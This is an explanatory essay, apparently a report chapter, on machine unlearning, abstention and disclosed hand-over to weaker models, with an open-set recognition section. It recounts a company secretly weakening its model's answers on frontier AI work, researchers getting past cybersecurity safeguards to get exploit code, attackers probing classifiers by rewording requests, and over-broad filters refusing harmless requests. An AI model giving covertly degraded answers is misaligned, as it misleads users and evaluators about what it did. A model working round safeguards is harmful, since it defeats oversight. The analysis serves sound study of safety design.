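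The fine-tuning took about one hour on one graphics processor, compared with more than 184,000 processor-hours for the original training. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on common benchmarks fell slightly, for example from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The new model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" when asked who he is.

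The model retained some knowledge of Harry Potter. It still included Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools and produced the wizards' insult "Mudblood" when given its definition. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) reports that removing this knowledge is harder than the original paper suggested.

This kind of answer is attractive for fiction. When the prompt begins "Ron and Hermione went", the new model continues "to the park to play some basketball". A user who wants a story gets one, the model doesn't reproduce the publisher's text, and nobody forms a false belief that matters. A refusal would be worse for everyone. The reply about the British actor is less attractive, because the user asked a factual question and got a false answer.

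### Training on plausible alternatives

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, dropped the dictionary of names. For each question in the forget set, they asked the model itself to write five plausible answers with the facts changed. They then trained it to prefer those answers to the original, by minimising:

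L = −(2/β) · log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_alt|x) / π(y_alt|x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_f|x) / π(y_f|x)] )

Here x is the question, y_f is the answer to forget, and y_alt is an invented answer. π is the model before unlearning, and π_θ is the model during unlearning. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how strictly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as y_alt becomes more likely than it was before unlearning and y_f becomes less likely. A second term keeps the model accurate on the retain set.

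The argument for this design is partly practical. Penalising the original answer without offering another leaves the model with no guidance about what to say, and it often says nonsense. "I don't know" is guidance, but it is so unlike the model's normal answers that learning it takes larger changes to the parameters, which can do more damage. An invented answer about an author looks much like the real one. Mekala and colleagues also added two measures that do look at the model's replies. One compares how free of gibberish the replies are with those of the retain model, again as a p-value, and the other is the share of replies that are sensible and consistent with the question. With 20 authors to forget, they obtained these results:

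| Training method | Forget quality | Match with retain model on gibberish | Sensible replies about forgotten authors | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model, for comparison | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Penalise the original answer only | 0.68 | below 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Prefer "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.0 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Prefer invented answers | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

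The "I don't know" model passes TOFU's test, scoring 0.37 against a threshold of 0.05, but fails when the replies are compared. This version of abstention training worked badly, often producing nonsense or contradicting the question, so the failure doesn't show that abstaining is inferior. A model that reliably said "I don't know" would count as sensible. With two authors to forget, the same method gave sensible replies every time, compared with 83% of the time for invented answers.

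Training a model to give invented answers doesn't by itself remove the knowledge. When Mekala and colleagues rewarded the alternatives without penalising the original answer, forget quality fell to about 10⁻¹². A variant close to Eldan and Russinovich's approach did even worse. A developer who only trains in a substitute may be left with a model that gives the false answer but still retains the true one.

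### Copying a model that makes things up

The retain model in these experiments was never trained on text about the forgotten authors, yet it answered questions about them fluently. Mekala and colleagues measured its confidence in those answers, meaning the probability it gave to its own words, at 0.89, compared with 0.99 for the model that was trained on that text. A method that matches the retain model perfectly would therefore produce a model that also invents biographies with confidence.

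Copying this habit matters little when the question is whether Carmen Montenegro writes romance, but it could harm the patient in the drug example. A model retrained without medical data may well tell the patient that ibuprofen and warfarin are fine together, and an unlearned model that says the same meets the standard exactly. The standard measures only whether the data's influence is gone, and was never meant to measure whether the answer is good for the person who asked.

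Mekala and colleagues recognise the danger of misinformation. Training on five alternatives instead of one lowers the model's confidence from 0.87 to 0.78, and they suggest that the developer could then filter out low-confidence answers. But the user would still need a reply when an answer is filtered out, and the obvious one is an abstention. They also leave open whether an unlearned model should say "I don't know" or behave like a retrained one that may hallucinate. Training on false answers might also affect a model's behaviour on other subjects, which a later section discusses.

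The standard also suits privacy better than safety. Kurmanji and colleagues argue that the meaning of "forgetting" depends on the purpose. If the aim is to remove a harmful bias, they want as much error on the forget set as possible, even if a retrained model would make less. The same reasoning applies to hazardous biology. Marosi and Antal's chess models handled check fairly well even though their training data contained no examples of it. A model retrained without a hazardous subject could likewise still be good enough at it to worry the developer, and matching that model would preserve the ability the developer wanted to remove.

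It isn't even clear which retrained model to match. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same four datasets in different orders, then used the same method to unlearn one of the datasets. The models diverged within a few steps, and the damage to their arithmetic varied by more than 20% depending on the order. They also prove, for a simple linear model, that each step of reversed training multiplies the differences left by the order of training, so two models trained on the same data in different orders can't both reach the same target. The proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone, so Mekala and colleagues' method, which also trains on the retain set, may avoid the problem.

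### Names are easier to replace than subjects

Harry Potter was a convenient choice because the books are full of words that occur almost nowhere else. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that non-fiction has fewer such words and more ideas, and that they don't know whether the method would work on it. Gu and colleagues write that substitution doesn't extend naturally to broad fields like those in WMDP, a benchmark of questions on hazardous knowledge.

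In the drug question, for example, a developer could replace "ibuprofen" and "warfarin" with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and let the model predict the rest. But understanding why the combination is dangerous requires knowledge of clotting, the stomach lining and how one drug can add to the effect of another. "Blood" has no harmless generic replacement, and a model that learned to avoid the word would be useless for many other tasks. The same is true of "cell", "protein" and "copy" in virology.

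Training on alternative answers can be done without distinctive names, but it requires facts in the form of questions and answers, which is what Mekala and colleagues designed it for. A thousand drugs make 499,500 possible pairs, and pairwise interactions are only a small part of medicine. The developer would have to hope that training on some of the possible questions generalises to the rest.

A yes-or-no question also has only one alternative answer. If two drugs are dangerous together, the plausible alternative is that they are safe. If they are safe, the alternative is a false warning, which could lead a patient to stop a treatment they need. Five invented genres for an author are all about equally harmless, but the invented answer to a safety question is often the most harmful thing the model could say.

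### A retrained model that admits ignorance

To retrain a commercial chatbot, a developer would repeat both the text-prediction stage and the later stages of training, including any that teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something. If that training worked, the retrained model would say that it had no information about Jane Doe, as it would for any other unknown person, and an unlearned model that did the same would meet the standard. TOFU's retain model hallucinated because its makers had trained it to answer questions about authors but not to decline them.

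The privacy argument rules out a refusal reserved for deleted people, but it allows abstention. A developer could check this by asking the model about Jane Doe and fifty invented people. If the replies about her look like the others, they don't reveal that she was deleted. Her privacy is equally protected whether the model guesses about all fifty-one or says "I don't know anything about this person" each time, but the second is clearly better for users.

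Some recent work drops the aim of making the model indistinguishable from one that never learned the domain. In *Distinguishable Deletion*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a model so that questions about the removed material produce a visibly different internal signal from other questions, and the system refuses when it detects that signal. They combine deletion with refusal because each has serious weaknesses on its own. A signal that singles out deleted material would be a liability in Jane Doe's case, but in medicine it lets the system refuse before it reassures the patient.

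The remaining dispute is mostly about wording. A model asked about a person who has been removed from its knowledge should reply as it would to any unknown name, but if a whole subject has been removed, it can usually say so.

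## The case for a disclosed hand-over to another model

A service that restricts a subject can still get the user an answer by handing the question to another model and telling the user it has done so. This gives the user more than an abstention would, and the user knows where the answer came from.

If the aim is to prevent misuse, the second model has to be useful without being capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic tried this approach with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, blocking access to capabilities the model still had. On some subjects, Fable 5 openly handed questions to another model. On another, it gave weaker answers without telling users, a practice Anthropic abandoned within two days, after an outcry.

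### What Anthropic launched

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations that defend software and infrastructure. According to the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with them, the two models have the same weights. Mythos 5 runs with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic had therefore blocked the public's access to some of the model's capabilities without removing them.

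Anyone who gets past the safeguards gets the full capability. Anthropic judged that a well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unguarded biology skills, for example by stealing the weights. A thief who stole one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models would get much less of that capability.

Fable 5's classifiers looked for three kinds of request:

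- **Cybersecurity.** They covered exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and offensive tasks more broadly.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic now covered most of both subjects, partly because the new model could do real laboratory science. With no special training, it predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell better than dedicated protein models did.
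- **Distillation.** This means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

When a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-most-capable model, answered instead of Fable 5, and the user saw a notice. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. In a test where the classifiers blocked requests without handing them over, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

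Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was a far better experience than a refusal from Fable 5. The hand-over also allowed an earlier launch. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately started by blocking almost all biology questions, because refining the classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Such a crude filter is tolerable only if people blocked by mistake still get decent help. A patient who asked Fable 5 about taking ibuprofen with warfarin in June would probably have triggered the filter, but Opus 4.8 could have warned them about the risk of bleeding.

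### The hidden exception

Anthropic treated a fourth kind of request differently: frontier model development, or work on the most advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training a model across many machines. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. It also pointed out that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

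For these requests there was no second model and no notice. Anthropic said it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness through methods such as these:

- Prompt modification changes the text of the request before the model processes it.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of parameters, so that the developer can change the model's behaviour without retraining the whole of it.

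All three leave the user with a fluent answer that is worse than the model could have given. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes a further promise that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". That is hard to reconcile with a safeguard meant to make some of those responses less useful.

It is also hard to reconcile with the constitution Anthropic had published in January, under which passing off a watered-down result as the real thing is a form of dishonesty. The user would get the same kind of answer whether Claude chose to give it or the company altered Claude from outside, as it was doing here, although one could argue that the constitution covers only what Claude chooses to do.

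Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of total traffic was small, but a few customers would have borne nearly all of the effect. If every organisation sent the same number of requests and all the affected ones came from 0.1% of organisations, those customers would have received weakened responses to about 30% of their requests. The true share could be much lower if the affected customers were among the largest.

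### Why Anthropic hid it, and why it stopped

When Anthropic reversed the policy, it explained why it had used invisible safeguards. Willison (2026) reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company argued that visible safeguards have to be robust because they can be probed, and that making them robust takes time. It said invisible safeguards can have a narrower target, so it could ship quickly with very few false positives, which are harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake.

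A notice lets an attacker see whether the classifier has fired. They can reword a forbidden request until the notice stops appearing, then keep the wording that worked. To stop this, the classifier has to catch many rewordings, including some that harmless users also write. Without a notice, the attacker can't easily tell a successful rewording from a failed one, so the developer can leave more harmless requests alone.

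The critics' main objection was about trust. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own field. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned AI", and worried that a later model might silently manipulate a workplace it judged unsafe. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the practice "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!* in the AI newsletter The Batch.

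Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 why a training run keeps slowing down, and the model's suggestions don't help. The problem may be hard, the engineer may have described it badly, or Anthropic may have weakened the answer. The engineer can't tell which. Even when the suggestions do help, the engineer can't rule out that Anthropic weakened them and that a better answer was possible.

Narrow targeting reduces the number of weakened answers, but everyone whose work comes near the subject still has to wonder about theirs, because someone outside the affected 0.03% can't know that they are outside it. The small percentage therefore didn't settle the argument. A visible hand-over may send more requests to the weaker model, but a user who sees no notice knows that the restriction didn't apply.

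*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and told Fortune it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Requests on frontier model development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests on cybersecurity and biology already did. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, the problem it had originally tried to avoid.

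The reversal did not satisfy critics who objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category entirely. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, and said this would increase the imbalance of power. The Batch compared the policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications, and said it was a concern even if users are told. Mowshowitz, however, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using the model to develop frontier models, whether for safety or competition, and that the secrecy was the serious mistake.

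A notice lets researchers raise that dispute in individual cases, although it can't settle it. A researcher who sees a hand-over can complain about it, report an error or take the work to another company.

### Hidden weakening and evaluations

Hidden safeguards would also make it harder for outsiders to test a model. Suppose a group wants to measure how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research, which Anthropic itself assesses before a release. If the test requests trigger a hidden safeguard, the group will publish the weakened model's score as Fable 5's true score. Regulators and other researchers might then underestimate the capabilities of the underlying model, which Mythos 5 users can access without some of the restrictions.

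A visible hand-over changes scores too. Lambert noted that the public wouldn't necessarily get the performance in Fable 5's published benchmarks, because Opus 4.8 would answer some of the prompts. But testers can see the effect and allow for it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has an evaluation tool that lets testers name a fallback model to take over after a refusal. Without a fallback, the tool records the refusal and the policy area that caused it, if there is one.

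Results for the next version of the model give some idea of how large the effect is. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. On a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. Anthropic could state all this in a note under the table. A company that uses hidden safeguards can't publish such a note for each affected result without revealing what triggers them.

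### Handing over as a third action

Chow's rule compares only two actions, answering and abstaining. Handing over can be added as a third by giving the second model its own probability of being right. Suppose that the first model has lost the domain and guesses with an accuracy of 0.25, the second model has an accuracy of 0.7, and an abstention costs 1. The expected losses are:

| Action | Calculation | Loss if an error costs 2 | Loss if an error costs 10 |
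|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.75 × cost of an error | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Abstain | fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Hand over | 0.3 × cost of an error | 0.6 | 3 |

If the penalty for an error is 2, handing over is the best choice. If the penalty is 10, abstaining is best, though handing over is still much better than letting the first model guess. Handing over and abstaining are equally good when the penalty is 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

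In general, handing over beats abstaining when the second model's probability of being right reaches Chow's threshold, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. For the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, the threshold is 0.999, so an accuracy of 0.7 is far too low. Any drawback of the hand-over, such as a delay, raises the threshold.

These figures assume that the second model always answers, but it could abstain when its confidence is low. Suppose its average accuracy of 0.7 comes from equal numbers of easy questions, which it gets right 95% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 45% of the time. If the penalty for an error is 10, it should answer the easy questions, at an expected loss of 0.5, and decline the hard ones, at a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.75, so a hand-over is now better than an immediate abstention even at the higher penalty. This requires the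 second model to be able to distinguish hard questions from easy ones.

The notice may also reduce the loss from an error, because a user who knows that a weaker model answered has a reason to check the reply before acting on it. If the average loss from an error falls from 10 to 3, the expected loss from handing over is 0.9, slightly less than from abstaining, even if the second model doesn't improve.

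Fable 5 handed questions over to Opus 4.8, the less capable model, because Anthropic was worried about the harm that right answers could do. If wrong answers were the only concern, Fable 5 should have answered everything itself. The calculation therefore needs the extra term for the average harm of a right answer. Suppose Fable 5 is right 90% of the time, an error has a loss of 2, and a right answer from Fable 5 does an average harm of 1. The expected loss from answering is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. If Opus 4.8 is right 70% of the time and its right answers do an average harm of only 0.1, the expected loss from handing over is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.67. Abstaining has a loss of 1, so handing over is the best of the three options.

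These numbers are invented, but they show that the policy depends on the second model's right answers being much less dangerous than the first's. That is plausible if the danger comes from advanced skills that only the first model has, but much less so if it comes from a single fact that both models can provide. In that case, handing the question over achieves nothing and the service should abstain.

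### Complaints about false positives

Anthropic set the classifiers to fire on many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so someone who tricks the classifier slightly will usually reach only the harmless material in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

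Lambert wrote on launch day that examples of the cybersecurity and biology filters firing were already spreading online, and that the filters appeared quite sensitive. He still thought Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them, because it told people about them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

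The problem soon got worse for programmers. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

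This supports Anthropic's earlier argument that visible safeguards have to be broad. Outsiders found a gap, and the company closed it in a way that made things worse for ordinary users. Outsiders might not have scrutinized a hidden safeguard as closely, but then Anthropic might not have learned of the gap either.

An August update to the biology filter reduced biology hand-overs by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, mostly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. With Fable 5.1, cybersecurity interventions per session then fell by around 60% in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them.

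Professional biologists gained little from these changes. Anthropic still advises against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development because virology, toxicology and molecular design continue to trigger hand-overs. An access programme instead gives these biologists Mythos after checking who they are.

### How Claude models hand over in late 2026

Anthropic has kept the arrangement and extended it to more models. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, are again the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two help pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, set out which model takes over:

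| Flagged request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | no hand-over |
| Frontier model development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | no hand-over |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Opus 5 answers the dual-use biology questions that Opus 5.5 must hand over, because Anthropic considers only the newer model capable enough to need the restriction. The scheme therefore depends on keeping older models in service. As each new generation reaches that level of capability, the gap between the model a user chose and the one that answers may widen.

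The last row is a change from June, when requests suspected of distillation also went to Opus 4.8. The reason is presumably that a competitor would find the weaker model's reasoning worth copying too.

In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to a weaker model. The classifiers check files, search results and saved memories as well as the typed message, so a hand-over can surprise someone who typed nothing about a restricted subject.

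Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a different arrangement for companies that build their own products on Claude. By default, a refused request fails with a code for the reason, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm". The company can instead have another model answer, and the response names that model. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send later messages in the conversation straight to the second model. Those replies still name the model but lack the marker that records a hand-over.

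Anthropic tells its customer which model answered, but the person using the customer's app finds out only if the app displays it. A pharmacy chatbot could receive a correctly labelled answer from a weaker model and show it to a patient without the label.

Anthropic has also made probing more expensive. It now charges for most requests that its biology, frontier-development and distillation classifiers block, even when the model has produced no output, and says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output. Anthropic chose the charged categories because they have the lowest false-positive rates, but a harmless user flagged by mistake still pays.

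### OpenAI's partial answers and routing

OpenAI has put more emphasis on teaching one model to give a limited answer. Its 2025 paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes the training method it used for GPT-5. Older safety training taught a model to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. That works badly for dual-use subjects, where a harmless student and an attacker may ask the same question. Safe-completion training instead evaluates the answer, and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules.

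The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. Suppose a detailed laboratory protocol scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation of the biology scores 0.6 and 1. The products are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the general explanation.

A single model can answer the safe part of a question and leave out the unsafe part, without handing over to a second model. But it still has the dangerous knowledge, and a jailbreak might get it to include what it would normally leave out. If Fable 5 hands the question over to Opus 4.8 instead, no jailbreak can get Opus 4.8 to reveal a skill that only Fable 5 has.

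A partial answer is honest only if the model says that it is partial. A model that says "I can explain how this works in general, but not give a protocol" is abstaining on part of the question. If it gives the same explanation without that statement, a student may think that is all the model knows. OpenAI said at GPT-5's launch that it had trained the model to explain its refusals and offer safe alternatives, which covers the clearest cases.

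OpenAI also uses hand-overs. After releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it routed requests to the older GPT-5.2 if its systems flagged them as a high cybersecurity risk. Security professionals could apply for trusted access to keep using the newer model for such requests.

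## Can a model recognise a domain it has lost?

Before a service can decline a virology question or hand it to another model, it has to detect that the question is about virology. Anthropic uses classifiers outside Fable 5 to do this. A separate classifier doesn't help a developer who publishes a filtered model's weights, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. Such a developer would like the model itself to detect these questions, but it isn't obvious how a model could recognise a subject it never learned.

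### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of these"

The difficulty is easiest to see in image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A classifier for ten kinds of object computes a logit z for each kind, then turns the ten logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier's ten probabilities always add up to 1, even when a picture shows an eleventh kind of object. A probability of 0.95 for "truck" therefore means that "truck" fits much better than the other nine labels, though it may still fit the picture badly.

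In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but left out the automobiles. The classifier tended to label automobiles as trucks. The researchers then fitted a yes-or-no test that uses only the "truck" logit to separate real trucks from the other remaining classes, and it classified 90% of the automobiles as trucks. Similar tests classified 75% of handwritten 8s as 3s and 75% of beavers as shrews. The classifier's internal features for automobiles had also merged with those for trucks, so the confusion arises before the last step, where the classifier picks a label.

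Unlearning a class often gives a different pattern from retraining without it. The truck test picked out about 10% of the automobiles after Kurmanji and colleagues' method, compared with 77% after simple fine-tuning. A detector that works on a model retrained without a class may therefore fail on a model that has unlearned it.

Ordinary test scores don't show whether a model recognises a domain it has lost. In *Deep Unlearning* (2023), a classifier learned to label dots from four overlapping clouds, one around each corner of a square. After it unlearned one cloud, it assigned that cloud's area to the neighbouring classes. Accuracy on the test data rose from 95.6% to 97.4%, presumably because the classifier had one class fewer to confuse. A developer who watched only that score would see an improvement, even though the classifier now mislabels every dot from the lost cloud.

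Losing a domain leaves at least some trace in a model's confidence. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, found that when an unlearned classifier assigns pictures of the forgotten class to a retained class, it is substantially less confident than it is with genuine members of that retained class. It is unclear whether this difference is large and regular enough to act on.

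### Leaving room for the unknown

Geng and colleagues trace the formal definition of open-set recognition to Scheirer and colleagues, who in 2013 proposed a measure called open-space risk. Open space, O, is the region far from all the known data, and S is the whole space of possible inputs. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier assigns a known label and 0 where it rejects. Then:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

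Suppose the known data take up a tenth of the space and the rest is open. A softmax classifier labels everything, so its open-space risk is 0.9. If it rejected nine-tenths of the open space, it would still label an open region covering 0.09 of the total space, plus the 0.1 near the known data, so its risk would be 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. A classifier could lower the risk further by rejecting almost everything, so Scheirer and colleagues add a weighted term for errors on the known classes and minimise the total.

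*Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reviews the methods that followed. One of the earliest for deep networks is OpenMax, which adds an output for "unknown". For each known class, it fits a Weibull distribution, a curve for describing extreme values, to the training examples furthest from the centre of the class. OpenMax uses this curve to estimate how likely a new picture is to lie too far out to belong to the class. It then moves a matching share of the class's logit to the "unknown" output.

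Suppose a picture has logits of 10 for "truck", 2 for "ship" and 1 for "horse". Softmax gives "truck" a probability above 0.99. If the curve gives a 60% chance that the picture is too far from ordinary trucks, and the other two logits stay as they are, "truck" keeps a logit of 4 and "unknown" gets 6. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.86 and "truck" 0.12, so the system rejects the picture.

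The energy score needs no extra output. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the logits (10, 8, 8) and (2, 0, 0) give the same top probability, 0.79. In the first case, though, the classifier found strong support for all three labels, and in the second it found little for any. The energy score preserves that information:

E(x) = −T · log Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1, the two sets of logits have energies of about −10.2 and −2.2. Low energy indicates a familiar input, so a system with a threshold of −6 would accept the first picture and reject the second. According to Zhu and colleagues, the energy score is less prone to overconfidence than the softmax probability.

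### When the unknown resembles the known

Open-space risk concerns inputs that are far from everything the classifier knows. But unknown inputs can also be close to known ones, as an automobile is to a truck, or a question about how a virus enters a cell is to ordinary cell biology. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied these closer inputs in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. In one test, they split aircraft photographs into 50 known types and 50 unknown ones, so an unknown aircraft might closely resemble, say, a C-47. They then counted how many of the unknown aircraft that the classifier was at least 90% confident about were accepted by the system as known.

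They did this with two encoders (the networks that turn a picture into features for the classifier), the older ResNet50 and the much stronger DINOv2.

| Encoder | Score used for rejection | Known aircraft accepted and named correctly | Confident unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | top probability | 10% | 48% |
| DINOv2 | top probability | 50% | 87% |
| ResNet50 | energy | 20% | 93% |
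| DINOv2 | energy | 67% | 98% |

The stronger encoder made the system better at naming known aircraft but worse at rejecting unknown aircraft that it had confidently misidentified. The last column doesn't give the total number of errors, because it covers only the unknown aircraft that the classifier was confident about, and that number may differ between the two encoders. The ResNet50 system also performed too poorly to be a serious alternative. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that a more capable model will automatically be better at recognising gaps in its knowledge.

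Chen and colleagues propose a stricter check that tests the particular class the classifier has suggested, rather than comparing one score with a threshold. For instance, it tests whether the picture is about as close to that class's training examples as real members are, and whether most of its nearest neighbours carry the same label. This cut the share of confident unknowns accepted from 87% to 7%, but the system also rejected 70% of the known aircraft. It still beat the other scores when all of them rejected equally many known aircraft. On photographs of birds, it accepted 20% of confident unknowns and rejected 41% of the known birds.

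A chatbot that refused 41% of biology questions to avoid virology would be of little use. These figures come from image classifiers and may not carry over to language models, but the conflict probably does. The closer a removed domain is to a retained one, the more harmless questions a system has to refuse to catch the ones about the removed domain.

### Using the forget set to train a detector

Chen and colleagues gave their system no examples of what it should reject, but a developer can train a detector on the forget set. Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024), in *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, give an idea of how much such examples help. They trained one network only to separate known from unknown pictures and a second to name the known ones. The first learns features that place the two groups far apart, then rejects any picture whose features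 are close to the average of the unknown examples.

They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen known picture as more likely to be known than a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing scores 0.5. With the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 as known and its four vehicle classes as unknown, their system scored 0.975. An ordinary classifier that had no examples of the unknowns scored 0.748. The advantage was smaller, 0.724 against 0.629, on a harder test with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. Animals and vehicles look very different, so the first result probably overstates how well the approach would separate neighbouring sciences.

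Filtering a language model's training data may also remove a domain only in part, a problem that these tests leave out. Marosi and Antal measured how far their Rust-filtered model was from knowing the language by continuing its training on unfiltered text. Before this further training, it predicted terms in Rust documents with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. It closed half of that gap within 9.4 million tokens, whereas the unfiltered model, trained from scratch, had needed 450 million to reach the same accuracy.

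The filtered model evidently already had most of what it needed for Rust, so a signal that tracks unfamiliarity would probably be weak, even on questions the model would get wrong.

### Does a model have to know a subject to refuse it?

A language model has one advantage over an image classifier. Both use softmax, but the language model applies it to a vocabulary that includes "I", "don't" and "know". The developer can therefore train it to answer "I don't know", provided that its internal activity differs on the questions that call for that answer.

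Many people would expect filtering to destroy that distinction. It seems natural that a model should first learn what dangerous biology is and then learn to decline it, as a security guard has to know what a weapon looks like. Rathi and Radford tested this assumption. The models they could afford to train were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and kept biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, after a classifier had labelled every token as medical or not. They compared three kinds of filtering:

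- Document filtering drops every page that a second classifier judges to be medical.
- Loss masking leaves medical words on the page but doesn't train the model to predict them.
- Token removal also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

Token removal was by far the most thorough method. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and about equally well on subjects less related to medicine.

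The filtered models' free answers to health questions were mostly wrong, and some of the mistakes resemble the automobile that became a truck. One model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying and social media, perhaps because the words look alike. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, explained that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Without further training, both models answered fluently about something they had learned, instead of abstaining when they didn't know about the thing the user had asked about.

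Rathi and Radford then tested whether the models could still tell medical text from other text. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to separate medical tokens from the rest. Probes on the filtered models did only slightly worse than probes on the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

In the more practical test, the researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models, which could already chat, to refuse consumer health questions in one sentence and answer general requests normally. They repeated the training with three random seeds, tested the models on new questions of both kinds, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which replies were refusals.

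| Model | Refusals of new health questions | Refusals of general requests |
|---|---|---|
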